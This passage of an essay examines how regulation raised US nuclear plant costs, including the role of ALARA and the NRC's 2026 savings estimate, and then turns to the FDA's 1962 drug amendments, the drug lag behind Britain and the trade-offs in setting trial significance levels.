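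Rules that changed during construction were especially expensive. A designer can easily leave space for a pipe in a beam while the beam is still a drawing. Once it is in place, workers may have to cut it, reinforce it or move the whole pipe system while other crews wait. Cohen describes sites where a new rule required equipment in rooms whose walls were already up, and others where crews chipped out concrete they had already poured. Some builders added features that no rule yet required in case a later one did, but many of those rules never came.

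New rules still force late design changes. After the NRC decided that reactor buildings must withstand an aircraft impact, Westinghouse changed the design of its AP1000 reactor in 2009, seven years after applying for approval. Builders in Georgia and South Carolina had to make the change on plants already in progress.

Quality control added paperwork to ordinary tasks. When two pipes got in each other's way at a conventional plant, a supervisor moved one. At Diablo Canyon in California, the crew had to tag the conflict, send it to an engineer, wait for a new drawing and get approval, which took days or weeks. There were thousands of such conflicts. Potter cites a 2017 estimate that quality control makes up 23% of the cost of concrete and 41% of the cost of structural steel at nuclear plants. The reinforcing steel is often the same material that builders use elsewhere, but it requires more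 documentation.

Workers at nuclear sites lost much of their time, partly because of safety rules. A 1980 study found that craft workers lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 hours to redoing work. Work often had to be redone because rules changed or inspectors interpreted them differently. Missing tools are mostly a failure of management, and Eash-Gates and colleagues treat them as largely independent of safety requirements.

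Delay also costs money when nobody is working, because the utility pays interest on what it has already spent. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $4,000 per kilowatt, the interest rate is 7%, and the average dollar is spent halfway through construction. The total is about $4,900 per kilowatt if the plant takes six years to build and about $6,000 if it takes twelve.

### Estimates for whole plants

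Potter cites a 1980 study which found that increased regulation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s raised the cost of a plant by 176% (a factor of 2.76) and its labour requirements by 137%. The study is almost certainly a paper by Soon Paik and William Schriver that Benson also cites.

That is close to the whole increase that the same researchers, with Roger Bowlby, later reported in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Projections of Cost and On-Site Manual-Labor Requirements for Constructing Electric Generating Plants* (1982), which used data on 103 nuclear units. Real costs per kilowatt rose by about 10.5% a year between 1967 and 1978, tripling over the eleven years. But the researchers wrote that they had "assumed" regulation to be the dominant cause, and they did not analyse other possibilities, such as lower productivity or a shortage of good sites.

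Coal plants offer a rough check, since utilities built them in the same years and often with the same contractors. Their real costs rose by 5.4% a year between 1972 and 1980. Over eight years, that rate adds 52%, while the nuclear rate adds 122%. If the factors that made coal plants more expensive raised nuclear costs by the same proportion, the increase specific to nuclear power would be about 46%. This estimate is rough, because the two periods do not match and coal plants faced new environmental rules of their own, but it is far below 176%.

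Cohen makes the most quoted claim, that regulation quadrupled the cost of a nuclear plant. Between 1971 and 1980, he says, overnight costs roughly doubled after inflation, and construction time grew from 7 years to 12, which roughly doubled the final cost again. He attributes both increases to regulation.

The second doubling depends heavily on inflation, although Cohen says he has set inflation aside. He illustrates the cost of delay with 12% inflation and 15% interest. At those rates, if the average dollar is spent halfway through construction, five more years raise the final bill by 88%, which is close to his figure. But other prices also rise during those years, so in constant dollars the delay adds only about 7%. Even if interest exceeded inflation by about 8 percentage points, as lenders might demand for a risky project, the delay would add around 20%. Regulation would then have somewhat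 more than doubled the real cost, if it caused the entire rise.

Cohen's own data give a reason to doubt that regulation alone caused the increase in nuclear costs. The engineering company that maintained the Department of Energy's cost database estimated costs for the typical nuclear project and for a small group of the cheapest ones. Between 1976 and 1988, after inflation, overnight costs rose by a factor of about 2.4 at the typical project, 1.35 at the cheapest ones and 1.25 at coal plants. Both groups of nuclear projects had the same federal regulator and bought the same materials at the same prices. They differed in labour, which cost $1,520 per kilowatt at the typical project in 1987 and $660 at the cheapest.

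So a utility could build a plant under the rules of the 1980s for less than the typical cost. Regulation may still explain part of the cost gap. Cohen thinks the typical projects suffered more from rules that changed during construction, and a utility whose plant was nearly complete when a rule changed would have been more unlucky than badly managed. But management must also explain part of the gap, because some builders finish designs before they pour concrete and others do not. Benson notes that the nuclear industry often started building with incomplete designs, which many critics blame for mistakes and delays.

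### Looking inside one building

Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and calculated how much each contributed to the rise in cost between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the rise. According to the 1988 edition of the cost database, indirect costs grew because of new safety rules and owners' reactions to them, but also because of poor scheduling, low morale and managers' preoccupation with inspections, so the 72% is not an estimate of regulation's share.

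To examine the causes more closely, the researchers modelled the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with work on the site. Other causes included slower work unrelated to safety staff and a new design with a much thicker steel shell.

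The 30% figure covers four decades and only the direct costs of a single building, which made up 3–4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. IFP's essay misreports it as the minimum share of the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1988 that regulation caused. The figure also omits some of the effect of safety concerns on that building. Westinghouse thickened the shell partly so that the reactor could cool itself in an emergency without an operator, and Eash-Gates and colleagues count that change under research and development.

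The study's productivity figures may matter more to anyone who wants to build a plant. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel that workers at nuclear sites installed per hour fell by 40%, and the amount of concrete fell by 50%. Productivity in the construction industry as a whole fell by about 14% over the study period. At the recent projects in Georgia and South Carolina, crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's planning guidelines assume. Safety rules can slow a crew, but a gap that large also suggests that the planners used unrealistic numbers.

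### Plants caught by Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Regulators paused licensing until February 1980 and imposed new requirements, including on plants that utilities had already partly built. The accident looks like a natural experiment because the rules changed suddenly and affected some plants but not others.

A 2016 paper by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected overnight costs for 58% of all reactors built worldwide. All three then worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power. They concluded that the accident "did uniquely affect the nuclear industry" in its overnight costs. They also argued that nothing in nuclear technology makes rising costs inevitable, since trends differed so much between countries.

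Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, whose earlier work the paper had criticised, responded in the same journal with *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*. They agreed that the accident raised costs but objected to almost everything else. They argued that overnight costs hide much of the expense of delay because they leave out interest, and that nobody could check the data because they were not public. The French figures, they said, omitted €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs, and the true total with interest was €106 billion rather than €73 billion. They also objected that the numbers for South Korea, the only country where costs fell in the modern era, came from the national utility without an independent audit.

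Koomey and colleagues also warned against overstating the accident's effect. Utilities had made 40% of their eventual cancellations before it happened. By then, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had forecast, and costs were already rising.

The accident's effect on costs depends on which plants one considers. Cohen says that applying its lessons raised costs by only a few percent. Potter reports an estimate that the required changes added 10% to the labour costs and 15% to the material costs of a new plant. Fisher, Paik and Schriver (1986), in *Power Plant Economy of Scale and Cost Trends*, compared 89 nuclear units finished before and after the accident, using a regression that allowed for size, region and the year construction began. Units finished afterwards cost 33% more, including interest.

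It makes sense that the last figure is the highest, because it includes rework and delay at plants under construction. But it may be too high, because among reactors begun in the same year, those still unfinished in 1979 were often already in trouble and might have cost more even without the accident. In the same regression, units in the South cost 20% less than units elsewhere, although the federal rules were the same in every state. This again suggests causes other than regulation.

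### Delay in the licensing process

Two older studies looked only at delay. Golay and Saragossi (1978), in *Effects of environmental protection and public safety regulatory practices upon light water reactor economics*, found that redesign and rework imposed by the NRC caused about half of construction delays, or 15 months on average. They thought the repeated changes were an inevitable result of how the industry had chosen to commercialise reactors, rather than the fault of inefficient regulators.

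Linda Cohen (1979) studied citizens' groups and local governments that challenged licences at public hearings. Some challenges caused long delays, which raised a plant's cost by up to 10%, but the challenges did not force major design changes. The Atomic Energy Commission's reviewers also had more work. Its report for 1971, quoted in ANS's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3*, lists a surge of orders between 1965 and 1968 and new environmental laws among the reasons.

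| Source | Cause considered | Cost considered | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 study cited by IFP | Increased regulation | Plants of the late 1960s to mid-1970s | 176% increase |
| *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* | All regulation | Total cost with interest, 1971 to 1980 | Fourfold increase |
| Eash-Gates and colleagues | Safety staff's interference with site work | Direct cost of the containment building, 1976 to 2017 | About 30% of the increase |
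| Fisher and colleagues | Finishing after Three Mile Island | Total cost with interest | 33% increase |
| Linda Cohen | Challenges at licensing hearings | Total cost, through delay | Up to 10% increase |

The estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. The two highest count nearly everything that changed as an effect of regulation, while each of the others covers only one way regulation raised costs. None of the lower estimates is a total, and adding them together would count some delays twice.

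How to classify a cost with several causes remains uncertain. If a new rule takes effect while a plant's design is unfinished and the contractor has no other work for the crew, all three contribute to the idle hours. Researchers will attribute those hours to regulation if they compare the project with one without the rule, or to management if they compare it with one run by a better contractor. The evidence indicates that regulation raised costs substantially, probably more because the rules kept changing than because of the equipment they required, but it doesn't support a precise percentage.

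That conclusion still contradicts people who think regulation hardly mattered. Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* accuses some progressive supporters of nuclear power of taking that position because they are uncomfortable with deregulation. The historical record better supports the institute's view that regulation did matter.

### How much of this was ALARA?

ALARA concerns the radiation that workers and the public receive in normal operation. Most of the requirements described above are meant for accidents, such as earthquakes, fires, burst pipes and the failure of cooling systems. Without ALARA, a plant would still need stronger pipe supports and a containment building. ALARA affects other parts of the design, such as the thickness of shielding and the space around radioactive equipment, and no study has separated out their cost.

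Devanney, the critic whose ratchet argument appeared earlier, uses "ALARA" for any safety measure that regulators demand because a plant can afford it. In that sense, ALARA could explain the pipe supports too. But a claim that broad is hard to test, and Devanney concedes that he cannot point to the regulation that makes plants expensive "because there is no single regulation." He blames incentives instead, arguing that a company in a competitive market must build cheaper or better to survive, whereas people who work under a nuclear regulator succeed by avoiding problems.

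Potter objects that every country has adopted ALARA, including those with cheap plants. China, South Korea, India and Russia consistently build for less than $3,000 per kilowatt, according to MIT's climate website. That is less than half the US government's estimate of $7,821 for a new large reactor before financing. Lower wages must explain some of the difference, and most of the foreign figures have not been independently checked. Even so, a rule that all these countries share cannot by itself explain why American plants cost so much more. Pielke concludes from such comparisons that the American cost escalation was a policy choice. That may well be right, but the comparisons do not show which policy was responsible.

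The US Navy also follows ALARA, and it has built more than 500 reactor cores. Its reactor personnel receive an average of 0.112 rem a year, well below what the average American receives from all sources. The Navy has still often controlled costs. It used one reactor design in 98 submarines, and it reduced the price of its Virginia-class submarines from about $2.8 billion to less than $2 billion in 2004 dollars. The builders cut more than 100,000 hours of labour by simplifying the design and automating more of the work, while every version kept the same reactor.

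But the Navy's reactors are not cheap. A 1961 naval study estimated that a nuclear-powered surface ship would cost about one and a half times as much as an oil-fired one, and the Navy has never claimed that nuclear propulsion saves money. Devanney counts the Navy among the organisations that reward people for avoiding problems, so he would not accept it as a counterexample. Still, the Navy's experience shows that costs can fall while ALARA is in force.

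As described earlier, Devanney argues that nobody knows what South Korean and Chinese plants would cost without ALARA, and that those countries' governments can restrain the regulator. He also says that South Korea's regulator changed its behaviour overnight when Moon Jae-in, an opponent of nuclear power, became president in 2017, and changed back when Yoon Suk-yeol took over in 2022. Researchers could test this by checking whether requirements and delays at Korean plants grew between those dates and then shrank. ALARA stayed in force throughout, so that pattern would be good evidence that politics matters. It would also make ALARA look less like the cause of high costs and more like a tool that a hostile government can use.

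American politics has also given the NRC reason to be strict, whatever its rules say about cost. The agency once tried to exempt materials that exposed individuals to no more than 1 millirem a year, which would have set a level below which doses didn't have to be reduced further. At public meetings, citizens called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges. Five states banned such waste from their landfills, environmental groups sued, and the NRC suspended the policy.

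### What the NRC expects to save

The NRC expects its whole 2026 proposal, which includes dropping ALARA and loosening the limits on releases, to save industry about $9.53 million a year. It expects to save itself another $704,000 and state regulators $244,000.

That is tiny for an industry of this size. American reactors have a capacity of about 100 gigawatts, so the saving is less than ten cents per kilowatt a year, even if reactors get all of it and the hospitals and laboratories that the rules also cover get none. At the NRC's discount rate of 7%, a permanent saving of $9.53 million a year is worth about $136 million today, or $1.36 per kilowatt. If ALARA had added thousands of dollars per kilowatt to the cost of a plant, one might expect removing it to save more.

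But existing plants have already spent most of what ALARA cost them, and they won't remove shielding because a rule has changed. Any larger effect would be on reactors not yet designed, as the NRC's chairman has suggested. The estimate is least informative about those reactors, because it depends on how many companies build and how much designers use their new freedom. The agency also says it could not quantify some of the savings.

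The savings from a small design change could exceed the NRC's figure of $136 million. If dropping ALARA let a designer cut 2% from the cost of a new 1,000-megawatt reactor at $7,821 per kilowatt, it would save $156 million on that reactor alone. It is unknown whether 2% is realistic, and 98% of the cost would remain. The NRC's figure doesn't rule out that ALARA matters to designers, but it does contradict the idea that abolishing ALARA will make nuclear power cheap at existing plants.

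The NRC also says that keeping ALARA can add costs "without a measurable safety benefit". As the previous section explained, no one could measure the benefit of reducing very low doses even if the agency's risk model were right.

### Did stricter review make plants safer?

Some of the new rules dealt with dangers that early designers had missed. Nobody had considered earthquakes in the design of nuclear plants until a utility proposed a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, near the San Andreas fault. Regulators had also overlooked tornadoes. Experts thought a meltdown was extremely unlikely, but one began at Three Mile Island after relatively few years of reactor operation.

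Bernard Cohen doubts that the rest of the rules were worth having. Apart from the lessons of Three Mile Island, he writes, no technical discovery justified more spending on safety, and research in the late 1970s showed that emergency cooling worked better than expected. He adds that complexity brings its own risks, because a plant with more pipes has more pipes that can break. Engineers he knew said privately that the extra money had bought nothing.

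Benson tested that claim by checking whether, among the 115 reactors in his sample, those that took longer to license had fewer incidents. American plants must report certain events to the NRC, such as unplanned shutdowns, failures of safety systems and releases of radioactivity above the limits. Benson counted these reports for each month from 1984, when standard reporting rules took effect, to 2020.

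Reactors whose operating licence reviews took 1% longer had about 0.4% fewer reported incidents. Average review times were nearly four times as long after the 1971 court ruling as before it, and Benson estimates that an increase of that size goes with 42% fewer incidents. He compared reactors in the same calendar year and controlled for their age, size, builders' experience and state politics. With different controls, the estimated reduction for a 1% longer review ranged from 0.27% to 0.51%.

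Benson does not claim that longer reviews caused the improvement. Utilities sometimes slowed the process themselves because they were short of money or expected less demand, so a long review did not always mean close scrutiny. A longer wait might also have given staff more time to test equipment and train before the plant started, but a utility could have had that benefit without the regulator.

His other results make it less clear how much the regulator contributed to safety. He found no link between safety and how long the regulator took to review a construction permit, although that is when design changes cost least. He also found no link between safety and the number of amendments that utilities made to their safety reports, many of them at the regulator's request. If scrutiny worked by correcting designs, plants with more amendments should have had fewer incidents.

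Experience seems to have reduced incidents much more than licensing did. The typical reactor reported about 97% fewer incidents in 2020 than it did in 1984. Most reportable events are minor, so a 42% reduction in them need not mean an equal reduction in the chance of a meltdown.

Even so, the study counts against the view that all the delay was wasted. Linda Cohen had similarly found that delays arose mainly because the NRC's own staff were unsure whether the reactors were safe. In her data, the regulator rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections at hearings, and objectors who relied on procedural tricks mostly failed. Delay caused by uncertainty about safety can be worthwhile if it brings information.

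Judging whether the benefit justified the cost requires knowing how much the rules changed the risk of an accident. Suppose a set of rules adds $1 billion to the cost of a reactor and cuts its lifetime chance of a major accident from 1% to 0.5%. The rules justify their cost if such an accident would do more than $200 billion of damage, counting deaths, evacuation and lost land. If they cut the chance only from 0.1% to 0.05%, the accident would have to do more than $2 trillion of damage. Incident reports cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

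### Deaths from the fuels that replaced nuclear power

Not building a reactor avoids the risk of a meltdown, but people still need electricity, and by the 1980s American utilities could generate it more cheaply from coal than from nuclear power. Coal smoke kills people through heart and lung disease. If excessive caution stopped utilities from building reactors, the deaths from the coal they burned instead would result from an error of inaction, and nobody would trace any one of them to a nuclear regulator.

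The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from countries that closed working reactors. Germany shut down about half of its nuclear capacity after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the policy cost $12 billion a year in total, more than 70% of it from those deaths. Their 2022 published version lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, with deaths still the largest part. Both estimates are well above any plausible saving from fewer accidents and less waste.

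After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut its reactors and imported more fossil fuel, which raised the price of electricity. In a 2019 working paper, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that households responded by using less electricity, and that more people died in very cold weather. They estimated that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident itself.

Both studies are about closing existing reactors, not about ALARA or regulation that makes new plants expensive. Because the German and Japanese reactors were already built, closing them saved very little money and removed a large supply of clean electricity at once. Excessive regulation has a slower effect. To estimate how many deaths it caused in the United States, a researcher would need to know how many more reactors utilities would have built under better rules, and how much coal those reactors would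 have replaced.

We cannot tell from the cost studies how many of the dozens of reactors that utilities abandoned in the 1970s and 1980s were cancelled because of rising construction costs. Utilities were also facing high interest rates and weaker demand than they had planned for. A reactor cancelled because its cost had doubled during construction might otherwise have replaced coal for decades, while one cancelled because nobody needed its electricity would not have replaced any.

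## Why might a drug regulator approve useful medicines too late?

A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Since the early 1970s, economists and pharmacologists have argued that the agency does too much to avoid approving harmful or useless drugs and too little to avoid delaying useful ones. Far fewer new drugs reached American patients after Congress tightened the law in 1962, but researchers have disagreed about how much of that fall the law caused and how it affected patients' health.

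### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

A company first tests a new compound in animals. It then sends the FDA a plan for human trials and runs them in stages. The early trials are small and are meant to find a safe dose. In the large ones, researchers randomly assign patients to receive the drug or to receive a placebo or an existing treatment. The company submits the results in a new drug application, and the agency's reviewers decide whether the drug is safe and effective for the uses the company proposes. Once a drug is on the market, doctors may prescribe it "off-label", for uses the FDA has not approved.

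Much of this procedure dates from 1962. Under the earlier 1938 law, a company only had to show that its drug was safe, and it could start selling if the FDA did not object within sixty days.

WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts how the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had recently joined the agency. She did not trust the company's safety data and pressed for more, Global Health NOW reports. By late 1961 it was clear that the drug caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application.

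The FDA estimates that thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. More than 2,500 of them were German and 17 were American. President Kennedy gave Kelsey the highest award open to a civilian government employee.

Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide became the standard example in favor of caution, and it was the right decision given what she knew at the time. The possible harm was large, the benefit was a better sedative, and waiting would reveal more about the drug's safety. The same delay could be wrong for a drug that prevents heart attacks, because some patients would die while they waited.

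Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, at first mainly about prices and patents, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. News of Kelsey's role built support for a stricter law, and in 1962 Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also had to show the FDA their animal results and their plans before testing a drug in people, and they could no longer start selling a drug just because the agency had missed a deadline. According to Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024), the government later re-tested drugs that the FDA had approved between 1938 and 1962.

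The pharmacologists Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975), point out that the new requirements would not have prevented a tragedy like thalidomide. The drug did work as a sedative, and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the old law. But they leave out the trials, in which about 20,000 Americans took thalidomide under loose controls, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The amendments gave the FDA power over such testing.

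### The error that makes headlines

*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a repost from FDAReview.org, argues that the FDA does more harm than good. It compares American drugs before and after 1962, drugs in the United States and abroad, and approved and off-label uses of the same medicines. Critics blame late approvals on the imbalance described earlier, in which victims can be identified after a bad approval but not after a late one.

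Wardell and Lasagna tried to count some of the deaths that late approval caused. For about five years, British doctors could prescribe a new kind of sleeping pill that was much less likely to cause a fatal overdose, while the FDA had approved nothing similar for sleep. American authorities recorded 1,514 accidental deaths from sedatives and sleeping pills in two years around that time, which implies at least 3,700 over five years. In New Zealand the safer pill had taken a third of the market, so Wardell and Lasagna reasoned that the United States could have avoided a third of the deaths, or roughly 1,200. They wrote that a new drug that killed so many people would have been "a major disaster", but that deaths from the lack of a drug had "gone unremarked".

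Their figure is rough because it assumes that the people most likely to take an overdose would have switched as readily as everyone else, and that the government would have promoted the safer pill. But they also identified a more general reason for the imbalance, that regulators had ways to count a drug's harms and no comparable way to count its benefits.

### New drugs before and after 1962

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious study of the amendments' costs and benefits. He counted "new chemical entities", drugs whose active compound had never been on the market. His figures, reproduced in teaching notes from Stanford University, show an average of 44 a year from 1959 to 1962, 17 a year from 1963 to 1966, and 15 a year from 1967 to 1970.

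Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments, using a model based on earlier demand, such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He fitted the model to data from before the amendments and used it to make predictions for later years. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that the model implied the amendments had cut new drugs from 41 a year to 16. Reason's *Trends* (1973) reports that Peltzman also cited evidence that the amendments had added at least two years to the development of a drug.

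Congress had wanted to keep useless drugs off the market, so having fewer new drugs was not necessarily a loss. Peltzman checked whether the missing drugs were the useless ones. Ratings by hospitals, state agencies' panels and the American Medical Association suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. He also expected doctors to abandon useless drugs as they gained experience, so sales of new drugs should have held up better once the FDA was screening them, but they held up no better than before. He concluded that the amendments had hurt consumers about as much as a tax of 5% to 10% on their drug purchases.

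The argument from sales works better for some drugs than for others. Doctors soon notice if a sleeping pill fails, but they need a trial to tell whether a drug prevents heart attacks, because they can't see this in their own patients. Wardell and Lasagna called Britain's four-year lead with clofibrate, a drug that lowers blood fats, a distinct advantage if the drug really prevented vascular disease. But they added that a large American trial had just failed to support its use in people who had already had a heart attack.

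In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas criticised Peltzman for attributing the whole gap between his forecast and the actual numbers to the law. Companies might already have found the easier drugs, as the FDA argued. Better methods of detecting toxicity would have made testing more expensive even without the law. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and companies, and the economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that firms would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even if the whole FDA staff "had gone fishing". The fall was sudden, which makes a gradual shortage of ideas a less likely cause, but the thalidomide scare could explain a sudden fall as well as the law could.

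Grabowski and colleagues used Britain to separate these causes. British companies had access to the same science, and thalidomide had been sold in their own country, but Britain did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain, which leaves a factor of about 2.1 for causes specific to the United States. Their full analysis similarly estimated that regulation had raised the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. This was more than a third of the total increase, and the other causes probably contributed too.

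Britain was an imperfect comparison because the researchers had only two years of British data from before 1962. Britain also began its own safety reviews in 1963, which would make the comparison understate the harm from American regulation. But data from the next few years supported their conclusion. After Britain began to require proof of effectiveness, the number of new drugs per dollar there fell by 58% from the late-1960s level, compared with 26% in the United States.

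### The drug lag behind Britain

A higher cost per drug hurts patients only if they go without a useful drug. To look for such losses, Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, compared when drugs reached each country between 1962 and 1971. Eighty-two drugs reached both countries, 14 of them in the same year.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
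| Drugs that arrived here first | 43, by 2.8 years on average | 25, by 2.4 years on average |
| Drugs available only here at the end of 1971 | 77 | 21 |

The lag was worst for diuretics, antibacterial drugs, and drugs for the heart, lungs and digestive system. The number of cancer drugs differed little.

Propranolol, a beta-blocker, reached Britain about three years before the United States. Beta-blockers slow the heart and reduce its workload. The FDA at first approved propranolol only for relatively minor uses, such as certain disturbances of heart rhythm. It did not approve the drug for angina, the chest pain of heart disease, until 1973, and in 1975 it had still not approved it for high blood pressure. American trials of other beta-blockers stopped for a time because the drugs were suspected of causing tumours in one strain of mouse. Between 1963 and 1973 the FDA approved no new drug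 for high blood pressure, according to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*.

American doctors could prescribe propranolol off-label, so its late approval for angina did not deprive every patient of it. But the manufacturer could not provide instructions for unapproved uses, and doctors who prescribed it for such uses had a weaker defence if a patient sued. Wardell and Lasagna report a survey of specialists at British teaching hospitals, who predicted that two-thirds of the angina patients taking beta-blockers would have worse control of their symptoms without them. The specialists also thought a fifth would have a worse prognosis, although many noted that nobody knew how the drugs affected prognosis.

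Britain's policy also did some harm. Wardell (1974), in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, found that new drugs had injured more people there than in the United States. He judged this harm a very small part of the total from medicines and concluded that Britain had gained on balance. One North American study found that medical treatment had caused 27 deaths among more than 6,000 hospital patients, only two of which involved new or recent drugs.

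But Britain also watched drugs more closely after approval than the United States did, with 80 part-time doctors following up selected reports of side effects. Such monitoring can find dangers that trials miss. A trial needs 300 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing a side effect that strikes one person in 100 and, by the same arithmetic, about 60,000 for one that strikes one in 20,000. Longer trials before approval would not have protected Americans from harms that rare.

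Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, admitted the lag but denied that it had hurt Americans. Time's *Medicine* quotes him as saying that the country had missed "no significant therapeutic breakthroughs". Propranolol makes his claim hard to accept. A major American textbook had reported that some experts considered it the most important advance in treating angina since nitroglycerin.

Schmidt's reply still exposes a weakness in the comparison, because a simple count weighs a breakthrough the same as the fifth version of a familiar pill. The FDA was also not to blame for every delay. Slow-release potassium tablets, which were safer than the older kind, reached the American market only in 1975, and Wardell and Lasagna wondered why drug companies and doctors, as well as the government, had not pressed harder for them.

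The lag lasted into the 1980s. *The drug lag*, a comparison covering 1977 to 1987, counted 70 drugs available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States. That gap was much smaller than in Wardell's decade, but the average delay was 1.9 years in both halves of the period, and heart drugs still arrived 3.2 years later in the United States.

### Reputation as a reason for strictness

Critics of the FDA treat strictness as a harm that is justified only by keeping bad drugs off the market. The Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter suggests that it has another benefit. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that the agency's reputation has been the main source of its power and has also limited it.

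Patients and doctors cannot test a drug themselves, so they rely on the FDA's approval. Approval is informative only if bad drugs usually fail to get it. In Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter said the public finds the agency's reputation compelling because people believe the agency has kept them safe and "generally 'gets it right'". Companies also benefit, because doctors who trust the FDA may prescribe a drug from a firm they have never heard of.

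On this view, an official who worries about the FDA's reputation is not necessarily being defensive, because one disastrous approval could lead patients to doubt every approved drug, including the useful ones. The official should count that loss of trust along with the injuries, and it justifies a stricter standard than the injuries would alone.

This account is hard to distinguish from the critics', because an agency that only wanted to keep its power would behave in much the same way. *Reputation and Power, a new theory of the FDA* (2010), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, summarises Carpenter as claiming that the FDA guards its reputation "for a variety of political reasons", which may not match the public's interests. In Leaver's study of electricity regulators, described earlier, concern for reputation led to decisions that cost customers money. *Drug Kingpin*, a review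 of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, praised the history but found the book less useful on "what makes regulators tick".

The British survey gives little sign that doctors adopt new drugs more slowly where approval is easier. They should be slower if strictness earns trust. Specialists in Britain had largely replaced older asthma drugs with salbutamol, a drug that American doctors could not yet prescribe and that most had never heard of. But Britain had its own safety committee and monitored drugs closely after approval, so its doctors may have trusted those safeguards rather than strict approval.

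### What a stricter standard costs

To approve fewer ineffective drugs, a regulator must either demand larger trials or reject more drugs that work. The significance level of a trial is the probability that a drug with no effect will pass by luck. Its power is the probability that a drug with a real effect of a given size will pass. Designers of drug trials usually set the significance level at 2.5%, counting only results in the drug's favour (a "one-sided" test), and aim for a power of at least 80%.

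Suppose companies test 100 drugs and 50 of them work. With a 2.5% standard and 80% power, the regulator approves, on average, 0.80 × 50 = 40 effective drugs and 0.025 × 50 = 1.25 ineffective ones.

If the regulator loosens the standard from 2.5% to 10% without changing the size of the trial, a drug's result must be only 1.28 standard errors above zero to pass, instead of 1.96. A standard error is the typical size of chance variation in the result. A drug with an 80% chance of passing at 2.5% has an expected result of 2.80 standard errors, which gives it a 93.6% chance of passing at 10%. The regulator therefore approves about 46.8 effective drugs and 5 ineffective ones.

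| Standard | Effective drugs approved | Effective drugs missed | Ineffective drugs approved | Share of approved drugs that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 40 | 10 | 1.25 | 97% |
| 5% | 43.8 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 95% |
| 10% | 46.8 | 3.2 | 5 | 90% |

Moving from 2.5% to 10% results in the approval of 6.8 additional effective drugs and 3.75 additional ineffective ones. This is worthwhile if the harm from missing an effective drug is more than about 0.55 (3.75/6.8) times the harm from approving an ineffective one. The first part of the move is easier to justify, since going from 2.5% to 5% requires a ratio above only 0.33, while going from 5% to 10% requires one above 0.84.

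These figures depend on how many of the candidates work. If only 20 of the 100 do, raising the threshold from 2.5% to 10% approves 2.7 more effective drugs and 6 more ineffective ones, so the change is worthwhile only if missing an effective drug is at least 2.2 times as bad as approving an ineffective one. The share of approved drugs that work also falls from 89% to 70%. Doctors might then stop trusting approval, as Carpenter's account predicts.

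Larger trials reduce the conflict. With about 54% more patients, the regulator in the first example could keep the 2.5% standard and still approve 46.8 effective drugs. But larger trials take longer, so patients wait longer for treatment.

### The best standard for each disease

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the significance level that would do the least expected harm for each of 25 leading causes of death in the United States. In an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explained the method in detail and chose the trial size together with the significance level.

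In their model, approving an ineffective drug exposes everyone with the disease to its side effects, and rejecting an effective one leaves them all with the disease. The trial also does harm, because some participants take a useless drug and each additional participant delays an effective drug for everyone else. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group adds harm equal to 4% of the harm from rejecting an effective drug outright.

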